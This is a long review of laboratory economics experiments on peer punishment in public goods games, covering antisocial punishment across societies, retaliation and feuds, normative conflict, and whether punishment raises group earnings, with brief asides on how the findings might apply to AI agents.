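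Some antisocial punishment may be careless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, had participants memorise numbers while they played. Those with longer numbers to remember punished contributors more but did not punish free riders more. *The cost of noise* (2022) describes online games in which the effect of a punishment was partly random. Participants spent more on punishment, but much of the increase was antisocial and cooperation did not improve. In both experiments, changing the conditions of play raised antisocial punishment without any change of culture.

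### Testing the cultural explanation

Herrmann and colleagues suspected that the students brought their societies' norms into the laboratory, and tested this with two national scores. The score for norms of civic cooperation, taken from the World Values Survey, reflects how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The score for the rule of law combines measures of how far people trust and obey society's rules, including the quality of the police and courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and in countries with a weaker rule of law, and both links remained significant when the analysis included both scores. Stronger civic norms also went with harsher punishment of free riders, but the rule of law was not significantly related to it.

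"Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" concludes that peer punishment complements formal law instead of replacing it, and is most useful where police and courts already work well. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes peer punishment could make up for missing institutions, among people or AI agents.

The evidence for these links is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The analysis of antisocial punishment covers nearly 20,000 decisions and treats each group of four as independent, but all the groups in a city share the same national scores, and Zurich and St. Gallen share the Swiss ones. The comparison is effectively between fifteen countries, which are too few to separate the rule of law from everything that tends to accompany it. Bryson and colleagues note that antisocial punishment is also linked to national income. They add that a readiness to punish contributors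 could itself weaken the rule of law, or some other factor could cause both.

The samples also limit how widely the results apply. The countries cover almost the whole worldwide range of civic norms, but none of the cities is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, and about 70 middle-class students can't represent a country. Choosing similar students everywhere makes the comparison fairer, but the results might look different among other groups, such as farmers or pensioners.

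Single-round games can test whether people in some societies have a taste for punishing contributors, because participants can't be avenging punishment from an earlier round or trying to influence a later one. Gächter and Herrmann ran such games in Russia and Switzerland and published the results in 2009 and 2011. Antisocial punishment occurred in the Russian samples and was negligible in the Swiss ones, which supported the cultural explanation.

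In a later test, *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (2023), Weber, Schulz and colleagues had students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play single-round games, and analysed the decisions of 360 of them. They expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, where the rule of law is weaker and people are more collectivist, but found almost none in either country and slightly more in Britain and the United States. The Turkish students were from a university in Istanbul, one of the cities with more antisocial punishment in the 2008 study.

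Differences between the two designs could explain some of this. In the newer experiment, a point removed only 2 tokens, and each member could assign at most five points to any other member. The ten-round game also gave students time to develop grudges. If antisocial punishment in places like Istanbul is mostly revenge, it should largely vanish in a single round. But that explanation does not fit the Russian results, which also came from single-round games.

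Punishment did not significantly raise contributions in Morocco or Turkey, although hardly anyone there punished contributors. With punishment, average contributions went from 4.6 to 5.4 tokens in Morocco and from 5.7 to 5.5 in Turkey, compared with rises from 7.1 to 8.1 in the United States and from 7.9 to 10.4 in Britain. The −0.90 correlation may therefore overstate the role of antisocial punishment.

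Weber and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what people expected of each other. Participants in all four countries were about equally willing to cooperate if others did, but the British and American students expected others to contribute more and were more likely to expect punishment for free riding. In the game with punishment, differences in beliefs about others' contributions accounted for 38% of the gap between the two pairs of countries, compared with 5% for differences in willingness to cooperate.

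These beliefs seem to reflect life outside the laboratory. In the World Values Survey, 5% of people in Britain and 6% in the United States thought that most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 14% in Turkey and 20% in Morocco. A meta-analysis of experiments from eighteen societies by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange (2013) found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trust each other more. Trust also tends to be higher where the rule of law is stronger, so an explanation based on trust partly overlaps with the one Herrmann and colleagues gave, but it focuses on whether people expect others to use punishment well rather than on how people use it.

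*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016) describes a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other, who could then pay to punish. Participants in the United States very rarely punished a partner who had not stolen, while participants in India did so about ten times as often. As long as the theft did not leave them poorer than their partner, the Indian participants punished thieves and non-thieves at similar rates. So antisocial punishment varies between countries outside the public goods game too, but it is much less certain which countries have more of it, and why. Barclay's summary for The Conversation, *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, reported that about 20% of all punishment goes to the most cooperative members, and that antisocial punishment was present in every society where researchers had looked. The near-zero levels in Morocco and Turkey suggest that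 the second claim depends on the design of the game.

The structure of the payoffs can matter as much as the country. For *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, they found the same harmful effect on cooperation. They then changed one rule so that everyone's return depended on the lowest contribution in the group. Members who gave less than the others now reduced their own return too, and could no longer benefit from the others' larger contributions. Under this rule, participants punished significantly less, contributed substantially more than they did without punishment, and ended up better off.

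## Retaliation and feuds when the punished can strike back

In the standard game nobody learns who fined them, so anyone who wants revenge has to guess. Nicklisch and Wolff point out that most everyday situations allow people to punish repeatedly, and that people can behave quite differently then than in a single round of fines. Economists began to test this by showing participants who had punished them and letting them respond.

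### One chance to hit back

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, working paper 2004, journal version 2008) added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's version of the game. After the punishment stage, each member learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them. They could then assign points back at the same prices, but only to people who had punished them. This restriction kept people from waiting until the last stage to punish free riders, when nobody could retaliate. It also kept other members from defending a punisher.

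Sixty students at Royal Holloway, near London, played ten rounds under these rules and ten without any punishment. Another 24 played the ordinary version, in which punished players could not strike back.

| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average with punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, counter-punishment possible | 3.5 | 8.4 | about 3 |
| Changing, counter-punishment possible | 3.6 | about 5.0 | 3.1 |
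| Fixed, punishment safe | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Changing, punishment safe | 6.9 | 10.4 | 9.3 |

(The working paper gives 3.77 instead of 5.0 for the changing groups, but the averages of its three sessions, 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83, come to 5.0.)

In all six fixed groups, people contributed more with punishment than without it, even though those punished could retaliate. But contributions fell from around 12 tokens, and over half of the participants gave nothing in the last round. In the fixed groups in Zurich, over 80% had given everything in the last round.

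Participants retaliated against 25% of punishments in changing groups and 30% in fixed groups. The retaliation was rarely milder than the original punishment. In fixed groups, 44% of retaliations matched the original number of points and 41% exceeded it.

This made people reluctant to punish. They used only about 13% of their opportunities, or 0.38 punishments per person per round. In Zurich the rate was still around 0.6 in the later rounds, when there was much less free riding to punish. In the fixed groups at Royal Holloway, punishment fell after the fifth round to less than one act per group per round, which Nikiforakis thinks may mean the cooperators gave up.

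The punishment that remained was also less effective. In fixed groups, only 30% of the people who received points gave more in the next round, compared with 89% in Zurich, even though the average fine was heavier (2.2 points versus 1.7). Nikiforakis suggests that free riders noticed how hesitant the others were and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

One way to understand the result is that retaliation raises the cost of punishing. If targets return 30% of all points, each point in the standard game costs the punisher an average of 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 tokens instead of 1, and the damage per token spent drops from 3 to about 1.6. In the Egas and Riedl experiment, punishment sustained contributions when this ratio was 3 and failed when it was 1, so moderate retaliation could be enough to stop punishment from working. The calculation counts only the expected loss of tokens, and people who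 particularly dislike conflict would be deterred more.

When people could retaliate against punishers, groups earned less than they had without punishment in nine of the ten rounds if membership changed, and in six of the ten if it stayed fixed. The losses shrank towards the end only because people had largely stopped contributing and punishing.

A few cases show how cooperation failed. In one fixed group, three members gave 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13. None of the three punished much, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions sharply. In another group, one participant spent most of his money on 77 punishment points, but contributions did not rise, and he eventually gave less himself. Cooperation held up best in a group whose four members had started with similar contributions.

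The samples are small, with six fixed groups and three sessions of changing groups, and the comparisons with Zurich are between different laboratories. The journal version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports the same overall pattern, in which cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

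A later experiment by Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) supports the claim about deterrence. Third parties could punish selfish behaviour in a single encounter, and the threat of counter-punishment reduced their willingness to do so by 80%. The selfish participants did not foresee this, so they behaved no worse than when punishers were safe from retaliation. Free riders at Royal Holloway may likewise have needed a few rounds to learn how little they had to fear, which would explain why contributions there started fairly high and then declined.

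Nikiforakis thinks the problem could be worse outside the laboratory, because free riders there are often stronger than the people they exploit. Larger groups may also make it worse, because everyone benefits when a free rider is disciplined but only the punisher faces revenge. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) studied unequal power directly in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, using a repeated two-person game between strong and weak players. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment did not make them any more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely both to defect and to retaliate.

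### Defending the punisher

Allowing people to punish punishers may help contributors as well as free riders. Members could fine someone who punished a contributor, or a second-order free rider, who leaves the punishing to others. Punishing people for how they punished, or for failing to punish, is called higher-order punishment. In principle, it could solve the problem of second-order free riders, because not punishing would no longer be the cheapest option.

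In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separately varied whether participants could avenge fines against themselves and whether they could respond to how others treated third parties. People took revenge, which lowered contributions. They also punished members who had failed to sanction others, which raised contributions, but by less than revenge lowered them.

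Denant-Boemont and colleagues found that contributions and earnings were significantly lower with five rounds of unrestricted punishment after each contribution than with one. Groups with five rounds earned less than they would have if everyone had kept their tokens. The rules may have caused part of the damage. According to *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012), the design gave participants an incentive to spread their punishment over all the available rounds.

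### How people avoid feuds

If the game allows only one reply, the original punisher cannot respond until the next round at the earliest. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, removed this limit. Everyone could see who had punished whom, and anyone could punish anyone else. Another punishment stage opened whenever somebody had punished in the previous one and somebody could still afford to punish. In the version where feuds could last longest, members also kept the same identification number throughout, so a grudge from one round could carry over to the next.

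Participants saw the danger of feuds and mostly avoided them, many by not punishing in the first place. Fehl and colleagues calculate that only about 7% of the groups went through enough punishment stages for a three-move feud to be possible. When feuds could span several rounds, people punished free riders much less, and contributions and earnings fell further and further behind those in groups where nobody could avenge a fine.

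The evidence about earnings is less solid than the evidence about punishment. *Feuds in the Laboratory* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, reported that total earnings did not differ significantly from those in groups without punishment or groups where punishment could not escalate. Both versions report that people held back from punishing to avoid feuds.

Counting feuds would be a poor way to judge whether a group's enforcement is working well. A group might have no feuds because everyone cooperates, or because nobody dares to challenge a free rider.

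### Thirty rounds of open-ended punishment

The experiment from 2011 lasted only ten rounds. Punishment often costs more than it brings in at first, but earlier work had found that it can pay off over 50 rounds if nobody can retaliate. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012 working paper; journal version 2015) tested whether it also pays off when people can retaliate. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three conditions. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target.

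In the standard condition, members had one chance to punish each round, and their identification numbers changed between rounds to prevent revenge. In the open-ended condition, they kept their numbers and could keep punishing for up to 34 stages. Others could still retaliate against a member who had spent everything on punishment.

| Condition | Contribution, rounds 1–15 | Contribution, rounds 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 | Earnings, rounds 16–30 | Points assigned, rounds 1–15 | Points assigned, rounds 16–30 |
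|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.9 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 | – | – |
| Standard punishment | 12.3 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Open-ended punishment | 12.7 | 12.5 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

In the first half, both kinds of punishment roughly doubled contributions but left earnings almost the same as without punishment. Under the standard rules, people punished much less in the second half, and each earned an average of 5 tokens more per round than those who had never been able to punish. Under the open-ended rules, punishment stayed high and the average gain was only 1.7 tokens, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.88).

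Most of the 3.4-token difference in earnings came from punishment itself. If everyone contributes one more token, average earnings rise by 0.6, and each punishment point destroys 4 tokens in total. In the second half, people in the open-ended condition contributed 2.2 tokens less than those in the standard one, which cost them about 1.3 tokens each. They also assigned about half a point more, which cost them about 2 tokens each.

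Participants in the open-ended condition assigned about 40% of their punishment points after the first punishment stage, when fines are often retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also report that free riders received significantly less punishment in the first stage than under the standard rules. Participants still spent more on punishment overall.

Two groups were responsible for most of the high punishment in the later rounds. In one of them, all four members were giving 20 tokens by round 18. In round 19, one member gave only 9, which gained that member 6.6 tokens and lost each of the others 4.4. Another member, who had 27.6 tokens, responded with 27 punishment points, the most the rules allowed, and this removed 81 tokens from the target. Including what the punisher spent, the response destroyed 108 of the 121 tokens the group had earned that round.

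In the next round everyone gave 20 tokens again, and the target retaliated with 10 points. The two members kept punishing each other heavily until round 24, while still contributing in full. Anyone who looked only at the contributions would have thought the punishment had worked perfectly.

This comparison depends heavily on two feuding groups, which limits what it can show. The direct difference in earnings between the standard and open-ended conditions was not significant either (p = 0.33 in the second half), so the experiment doesn't establish that retaliation makes groups poorer. In the last five rounds, groups with open-ended punishment earned 3.2 tokens more than those without punishment. This difference was also not significant, but groups with open-ended punishment might eventually have done better. The experiment does undermine the expectation that punishment reliably leaves groups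 better off if people are patient enough. Comparing each condition's median group, which reduces the influence of the feuds, leads to the same conclusion.

### Seventy-one vendettas

Feuds can be common. Fehl and colleagues observed 71 of them among 96 biology students in Germany and Austria. The students played three periods in groups of four, with new partners each time. In each period, they chose whether to contribute €1 and then had five rounds in which to punish each other, with full information about who had punished whom. Fehl and colleagues counted a feud when one person punished another, the target punished back, and the first punished again. There was about one feud per group in each period, compared with 0.03 per group in the experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann.

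The rules may explain much of the difference. Nikiforakis and Engelmann let people spend all their remaining money on a single punishment, so anyone who started a fight risked losing everything. Fehl and colleagues gave each participant €20 and capped spending on each punishment at €1, which took €3 from the target. Participants could also be sure they would never meet the same people again after the five rounds. This suggests that capping fines could make feuds smaller but more common, because people can afford to start them, though no experiment here tested this directly.

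Whether a punishment set off a feud depended partly on whether it looked deserved. A feud followed in 23% of cases when a contributor punished a non-contributor, and in about half of cases when a non-contributor punished a contributor or when both had made the same choice.

The risk of a feud was higher for people who punished without good reason, which bears on whether the power to punish favours cooperators. Fehl and colleagues suggest that this risk could discourage antisocial punishment in long-term relationships. But contributors punishing non-contributors accounted for 106 of the 174 punishments in the first round, and even at the lower rate these started about 24 feuds. People who enforce the norm most often therefore run into many feuds too, even if each fine is relatively safe. The risk also depends on how severe the fine is, as the 27-point response in Melbourne suggests. In the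 students' feuds, heavier fines drew heavier retaliation.

Feuds lasted an average of 3.9 of the five punishment rounds, and 46% ended only because the game moved on. Students who took part in feuds finished with an average of €10.44, and those who never did finished with €17.05. Both amounts are below the €20 everyone started with, so the students would on average have had more money if nobody had contributed or punished.

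Cooperation still rose, from 48% of participants in the first period to 72% in the third. Fehl and colleagues attribute this to the first punishment round, in which most fines went to non-contributors. But the experiment had no comparison group without punishment or without retaliation, so it is hard to know how much of the increase punishment caused.

Feuds were much rarer in a two-person version of the game, which another 42 students played, with only 12 feuds in 105 games. Someone in a pair can respond to a free rider by no longer cooperating, which hurts nobody else. In a group of four, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the members who contributed, so punishment is the only way to target one person. Larger groups would therefore have more use for punishment and also be more prone to feuds.

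### When members disagree about what is fair

In the games so far, every member gets the same return from the pot, so the obvious standard is for everyone to give the same amount. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave members of the same group different returns. This creates a normative conflict, in which several plausible rules of behavior contradict each other.

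Suppose two members of a group get back 0.5 tokens for each token in the pot and the other two get 0.3. If everyone contributes 20, the first two earn 40 each and the others 24. One reasonable rule is that everyone should contribute equally. Another is that everyone should earn the same, which requires the low-return members to give only about 8.6 tokens each if the first two give 20 each. Each member then earns 28.6. A low-return member who gives 9 tokens is a free rider under the first rule and slightly generous under the second.

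When someone punishes that member, both may believe they are in the right. The punisher thinks they are enforcing a norm, but the target thinks the fine is undeserved and retaliates. The punisher then sees a free rider attacking someone for enforcing the rules. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when there was such a conflict.

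This kind of feud can arise without any spiteful or exploitative members. Excluding people with a record of antisocial punishment wouldn't prevent it, and neither would making everyone more committed to fairness if they still disagreed about what fairness requires. It also complicates the labels "prosocial" and "antisocial", because the usual definition is based on the assumption that equal contributions are the right standard. Under that definition, a high-return member who gives 20 and fines someone who gives 9 is punishing prosocially, and the retaliation is antisocial.

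Groups of people, companies or AI agents will often be in this position when their members have different resources and benefit differently from a common project. The standard experiments use identical members, so they probably overestimate how often people will accept a fine.

### Information and communication

In some experiments, higher-order punishment raised both cooperation and efficiency. It did so when participants had full information about who had punished whom, including in earlier rounds, when anyone could punish anyone else, and when the number of punishment stages was not too far out of proportion to the number of contribution stages. Under those conditions, a member who fines a contributor risks being recognised and fined by the others, and someone who punishes a free rider can expect support.

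These conditions help explain why the results differ. At Royal Holloway, participants could hit back only at people who had punished them, so nobody else could defend a punisher or discipline an unjust one. The open-ended groups in Melbourne had full information and few restrictions, but could go through dozens of punishment stages for each contribution decision. Denant-Boemont and colleagues, and Fehl and colleagues, allowed five stages. Perhaps a little higher-order punishment lets a group correct abuses, while unlimited amounts leave too much room for feuds. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differ in several other ways.

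AI agents whose actions are logged could meet the information condition more easily than most human groups. But a complete record did not prevent feuds among the Melbourne participants.

Whether group members can talk to each other may matter more than whether they can strike back. In an experiment by Giulia Andrighetto and co-authors (2016), groups contributed more when they could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish. People can say what they expect in a message, whereas someone who is fined has to guess whether the fine was a demand, a mistake or an insult. Communication could also let people agree on a standard before anyone breaks it. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair report that early communication has benefits in groups whose members' interests differ, but that these groups still have trouble governing themselves.

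### Why people strike back

People often return exactly as many points as they received, which suggests that they want to get even. Fehl and colleagues interpret the replies in their experiment as attempts to restore equity between two people who each see themselves as the victim. The researchers also mention another possible motive, a wish to show strength or avoid losing face.

Some retaliation may be strategic. In the Royal Holloway experiment, 41% of answers to a fine in fixed groups were harsher than the original fine, compared with 13% in changing groups. This difference is consistent with people using retaliation as a deterrent, since teaching others not to punish is useful only if you will meet them again. However, the fixed-group figure is based on fewer than 30 answers, and people may also get angrier at someone they have to keep dealing with.

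After the first period, participants could guess that punishment would end after five rounds. In each of the next two periods, ten of the 96 biology students spent heavily on punishment in the fifth round, when they expected that nobody could reply. Much of this was revenge for earlier fines that they had left unanswered, apparently waiting until it was safe to retaliate. Deterrence can't explain this, because they would never meet the targets again and so gained nothing by teaching them a lesson.

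## Whether punishment leaves groups better off

Higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings. Students in the feud experiment cooperated more in the third period than in the first, but on average finished with less money than they had been given. In the experiment that varied the cost and force of a punishment point, groups earned least in the only condition where punishment kept contributions up.

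The rules of a game determine how much extra cooperation punishment has to produce before it pays for itself. In the standard game, each additional token in the pot raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, and each punishment point lowers them by 4. Punishment therefore makes the group richer only if members contribute more than 6.7 extra tokens for every point they assign. With *n* members, a marginal per capita return of *a*, and a loss of *k* tokens to the target for each point, which costs the punisher 1, the condition is:

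extra tokens contributed per point assigned > (1 + *k*) / (*na* − 1)

A group can meet this condition if free riders respond strongly to each fine. It is much easier if the threat of a fine is enough, because an unused threat costs nothing. Two experiments from 2008 reached opposite conclusions about whether people manage this.

### Pairs in which the top earners did not punish

In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 students from the Boston area play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, and when a game ended the computer assigned everyone a new partner. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting earned the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner.

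| Partner's gain from cooperation | Punishment possible? | Cooperative choices | Punishing choices | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The last column follows from the rules and the percentages. A cooperative choice adds 1 unit to the pair's combined earnings in the first version and 2 in the second. A defection only moves a unit from one player to the other, and a punishment destroys 5 units.

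Cooperation more than doubled in the first version, but Dreber and colleagues found no significant change in average earnings in either version. Each punishment had to produce five more cooperative choices to pay for itself in the first version and 2.5 in the second. Judging by the percentages, it produced about 4.1 and 2.9, so punishment came close to breaking even in both.

Within the groups that could punish, people who punished more earned less. The five highest earners in the first version never punished anyone. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. Punishing costs the player 1 unit, whereas defecting earns the player 1.

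To check whether the high earners had just been lucky enough to meet partners who gave them no reason to punish, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what people did immediately after a partner had defected. Those who punished more often still earned less. The pattern also held in the last quarter of the games, so experience did not make punishment profitable. The researchers conclude that costly punishment may have evolved for some purpose other than cooperation, such as establishing dominance.

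Neither how often people cooperated nor how often they defected was significantly related to their earnings. The power to punish made cooperation more common, but there was no sign that it made cooperators earn more than defectors.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that this design differs fundamentally from those in most punishment research. Players had to choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas in the standard game they contribute first and punish afterwards. Pairs also need punishment less than larger groups do, because a player can stop cooperating with a defector.

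This is a good reason not to apply the result directly to larger groups. Dreber and colleagues defend their design on other grounds. It allows retaliation, and punishing someone often does mean giving up the chance to do something else. They also acknowledge that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments. Bone and colleagues found no added benefit from punishment in pairs with unequal power either, so the equal power of the players in Dreber and colleagues' experiment may not explain the result.

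Finding out whether punishment benefits a group requires comparing groups that can punish with groups that can't. Even in a larger group, a finding that punishers earn less than others would not show that punishment harms the group. Contributors who leave the punishing to others avoid its cost, so punishers will often earn less even if everyone would be poorer without them.

### Ten rounds and fifty rounds

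Gächter, Renner and Sefton made that comparison in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). They suspected that earlier experiments had been too short for the benefits of punishment to exceed its costs. They recruited 207 people, who played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds and knew from the start how many. Each member received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed to the group project returned 0.5 tokens to every member. A punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person punished.

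The first two columns of results below come from *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008). The last two follow from those figures and the rules of the game.

| Length of game | Change in contributions | Change in earnings per round | Points assigned per person per round | Extra tokens contributed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | +3.6 | −4.7 | about 1.6 | about 2 |
| 50 rounds | +9.6 | about +3 | about 0.45 | about 21 |

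Under these rules, each punishment point had to raise contributions by 8 tokens to break even. The increase was far too small in the short games and easily large enough in the long ones. Members earned 20 tokens each if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did, so the loss of 4.7 tokens in the short games was almost half of what they could have gained by cooperating. A University of Nottingham press release, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), nevertheless describes this harm as moderate.

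Yong reports that people who expected 50 rounds contributed more in the first ten than people who expected only ten, punished less severely, and already earned more. The gain in the long games therefore did not come only from having more rounds to recover early losses. According to the press release, when people expected a long game, the possibility of punishment alone was usually enough to keep them contributing.

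Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when free riders no longer feared later punishment and punishers had nothing left to gain. Some people still paid to punish, which Sefton attributes to emotion. The fall suggests that much of the cooperation depended on people expecting to meet again, so a known end date could undo it.

Some theories hold that punishment evolved through group selection, in which groups with punishers outcompete groups without them. This requires punishment to raise a group's average earnings. Dreber and colleagues found no such increase and regard this as evidence against group selection. Gächter, Renner and Sefton did find an increase and, in a passage quoted by Reason, say their results support group selection.

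The findings are compatible, since games in the Boston experiment lasted between one and nine rounds, closer to the short games in Nottingham than to the long ones. Dreber and colleagues also note that in most earlier experiments punishment either lowered earnings or made no significant difference, and only one found an increase.

### When more time is not enough

Later experiments support the idea that punishment lowers earnings most at the beginning. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), groups that could fine each other earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. The earnings of the groups that could fine then rose steadily, while the other groups' earnings stayed flat or fell. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also found a gain from punishment in the second half of their 30-round games,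 though not when people could take revenge.

The gain also depends on people seeing accurately what others contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared 50-round games with accurate and inaccurate information. With accurate information, more severe punishment raised both contributions and earnings after punishment costs. With inaccurate information, the standard form of punishment significantly lowered earnings, even in the long run. Very severe punishment raised contributions enough to offset its costs, so groups earned about as much as those without punishment.

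The deterrence condition helps explain this, since people with inaccurate information will sometimes fine contributors by mistake.

Early losses matter even more if people need their earnings to contribute later. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) had groups of four play 20-round games in which each member's earnings from one round became their endowment for the next. Only a few of the groups that could punish achieved lasting cooperation.

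Suppose the group in the worked example played under this rule and multiplied its wealth by 1.6 in every round of full cooperation. The 36 tokens it lost to punishment in the first round would have grown to about 377 after five more rounds. In the standard game, members receive a new endowment each round, so the loss stays at 36 tokens. Companies or AI agents that reinvest their earnings would be closer to the situation Rockenbach and Wolff studied.

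### Testing 360 versions of the game

By 2026 there were over 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies on rewards and punishments, supports the view that punishment increases cooperation. But more cooperation does not necessarily mean higher earnings. Alsobay and colleagues add that earlier studies differ in so many ways at once that pooling them cannot show how much each difference matters. Researchers may also be less likely to publish experiments in which punishment had no effect.

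Alsobay and colleagues therefore varied 14 features of the game in a single project. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. The marginal per capita return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Some groups could chat, see each other's earnings, or pay to reward one another. The cost and impact of punishment varied too.

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in April 2026, reports an online experiment with 7,100 participants. The researchers ran it in two waves. In the first, they spread 320 conditions evenly across the possible combinations of rules and ran each condition once. In the second, they drew 20 new combinations at random and ran each with and without punishment, for 40 more conditions of 8 to 12 groups each. The second wave covered fewer games but measured each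 more precisely.

To compare such different games, they used normalised efficiency, the rescaled measure on which full free riding counts as 0 and full cooperation as 1:

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes fully − earnings if nobody contributes)

Suppose two groups of ten players each have 200 coins in total, and both contribute half. The experimenter doubles the first group's pot and quadruples the second's.

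| Multiplier | Earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if all contribute fully | Earnings if they contribute half | Plain efficiency | Normalised efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Plain efficiency makes the first group look more cooperative, although both groups contributed the same share. Normalised efficiency is 0.5 for both. If members of the first group then lose 60 coins in total by punishing each other, they end with 240 coins and a normalised efficiency of 0.2.

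Punishment raised contributions in both waves, but groups did not earn more on average.

| | Contributions without punishment | With punishment | Normalised efficiency without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The fall in efficiency was statistically significant in the first wave (p = 0.005) and just short of significance in the second (p = 0.056). The evidence that punishment raises contributions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers average earnings, but neither wave provides evidence that punishment raises average earnings.

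Without punishment or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of the endowment that members contribute. Contributions of 80% would therefore give an efficiency of about 0.80 if punishing were free. The actual efficiency was 0.63, so punishment lowered it by about 0.17, while the increase in contributions raised it by only about 0.07. In the second wave, punishment lowered efficiency by about 0.14 and higher contributions raised it by 0.08. These estimates are rough because some groups could also reward each other, and large groups and long games count for more in the average contribution.

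These groups also had little to gain, because they already contributed almost three-quarters of their endowments without punishment. In the long Nottingham games, punishment raised contributions by 9.6 tokens out of 20, so groups without it must have contributed 10.4 or less. An online group that started at 73% could have added at most 5.4 tokens. Punishment may look worse in this experiment partly because the participants were already cooperative.

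The averages also hide large differences between games. In the second wave, punishment lowered efficiency by 44% under one set of rules (from 0.72 to 0.40) and raised it by 29% under another (from 0.63 to 0.81). The abstract in *Science* gives a range from −44% to +43%, but the +43% comes from the first wave, where Alsobay and colleagues ran each condition only once and so grouped similar ones together.

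The true range is probably narrower than either of these. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between the games account for 37% of the variation in the second wave's results, and that sampling error accounts for the rest. With that much error, the highest and lowest of twenty estimates usually exaggerate the true extremes. The researchers' tests still indicate that the effect of punishment varies between games, so an average would be a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to allow it.

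### What predicted success

Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on data from the first wave to predict how efficient groups would be with punishment. The models' inputs were the rules of each game and the efficiency of groups that played it without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a kind of regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero. It included interactions between pairs of features.

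The researchers tested which features the model relied on by shuffling the values of one feature at a time across the second-wave games and measuring how much worse its predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Relationship with efficiency under punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Higher |
| Endowment starts in the shared pot | 18% | Higher if members can withdraw any amount, lower if they must withdraw all or nothing |
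| More rounds | 11.5% | Higher only if members can chat |
| Members can reward each other | 4.6% | Higher |
| Greater impact of punishment relative to its cost | about 0% | Too weak to matter |

Communication was more than three times as important as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chat lets members agree on what they expect from each other and coordinate their fines. In the worked example, agreeing to assign A five points instead of nine would still have made free riding unprofitable and would have saved the group 16 tokens.

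However, the 60% figure may not be entirely about punishment. Groups that can talk tend to cooperate more even without it. The model included each game's efficiency without punishment to account for this, but in the first wave that measure was noisy because it usually came from a single group. Communication may therefore have given the model extra information about how cooperative a group would have been without punishment.

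The second most important feature, which researchers have rarely studied, is whether members' money started in their own accounts, so that they chose how much to put in the pot, or started in the pot, so that they chose how much to take out. The choice is financially the same, but starting in the pot made punishment more effective when members could withdraw any amount and less effective when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. Whether members faced that all-or-nothing choice was the third most important feature. Nobody seems to have predicted the interaction between these two features, and Alsobay and colleagues call it surprising, so it needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

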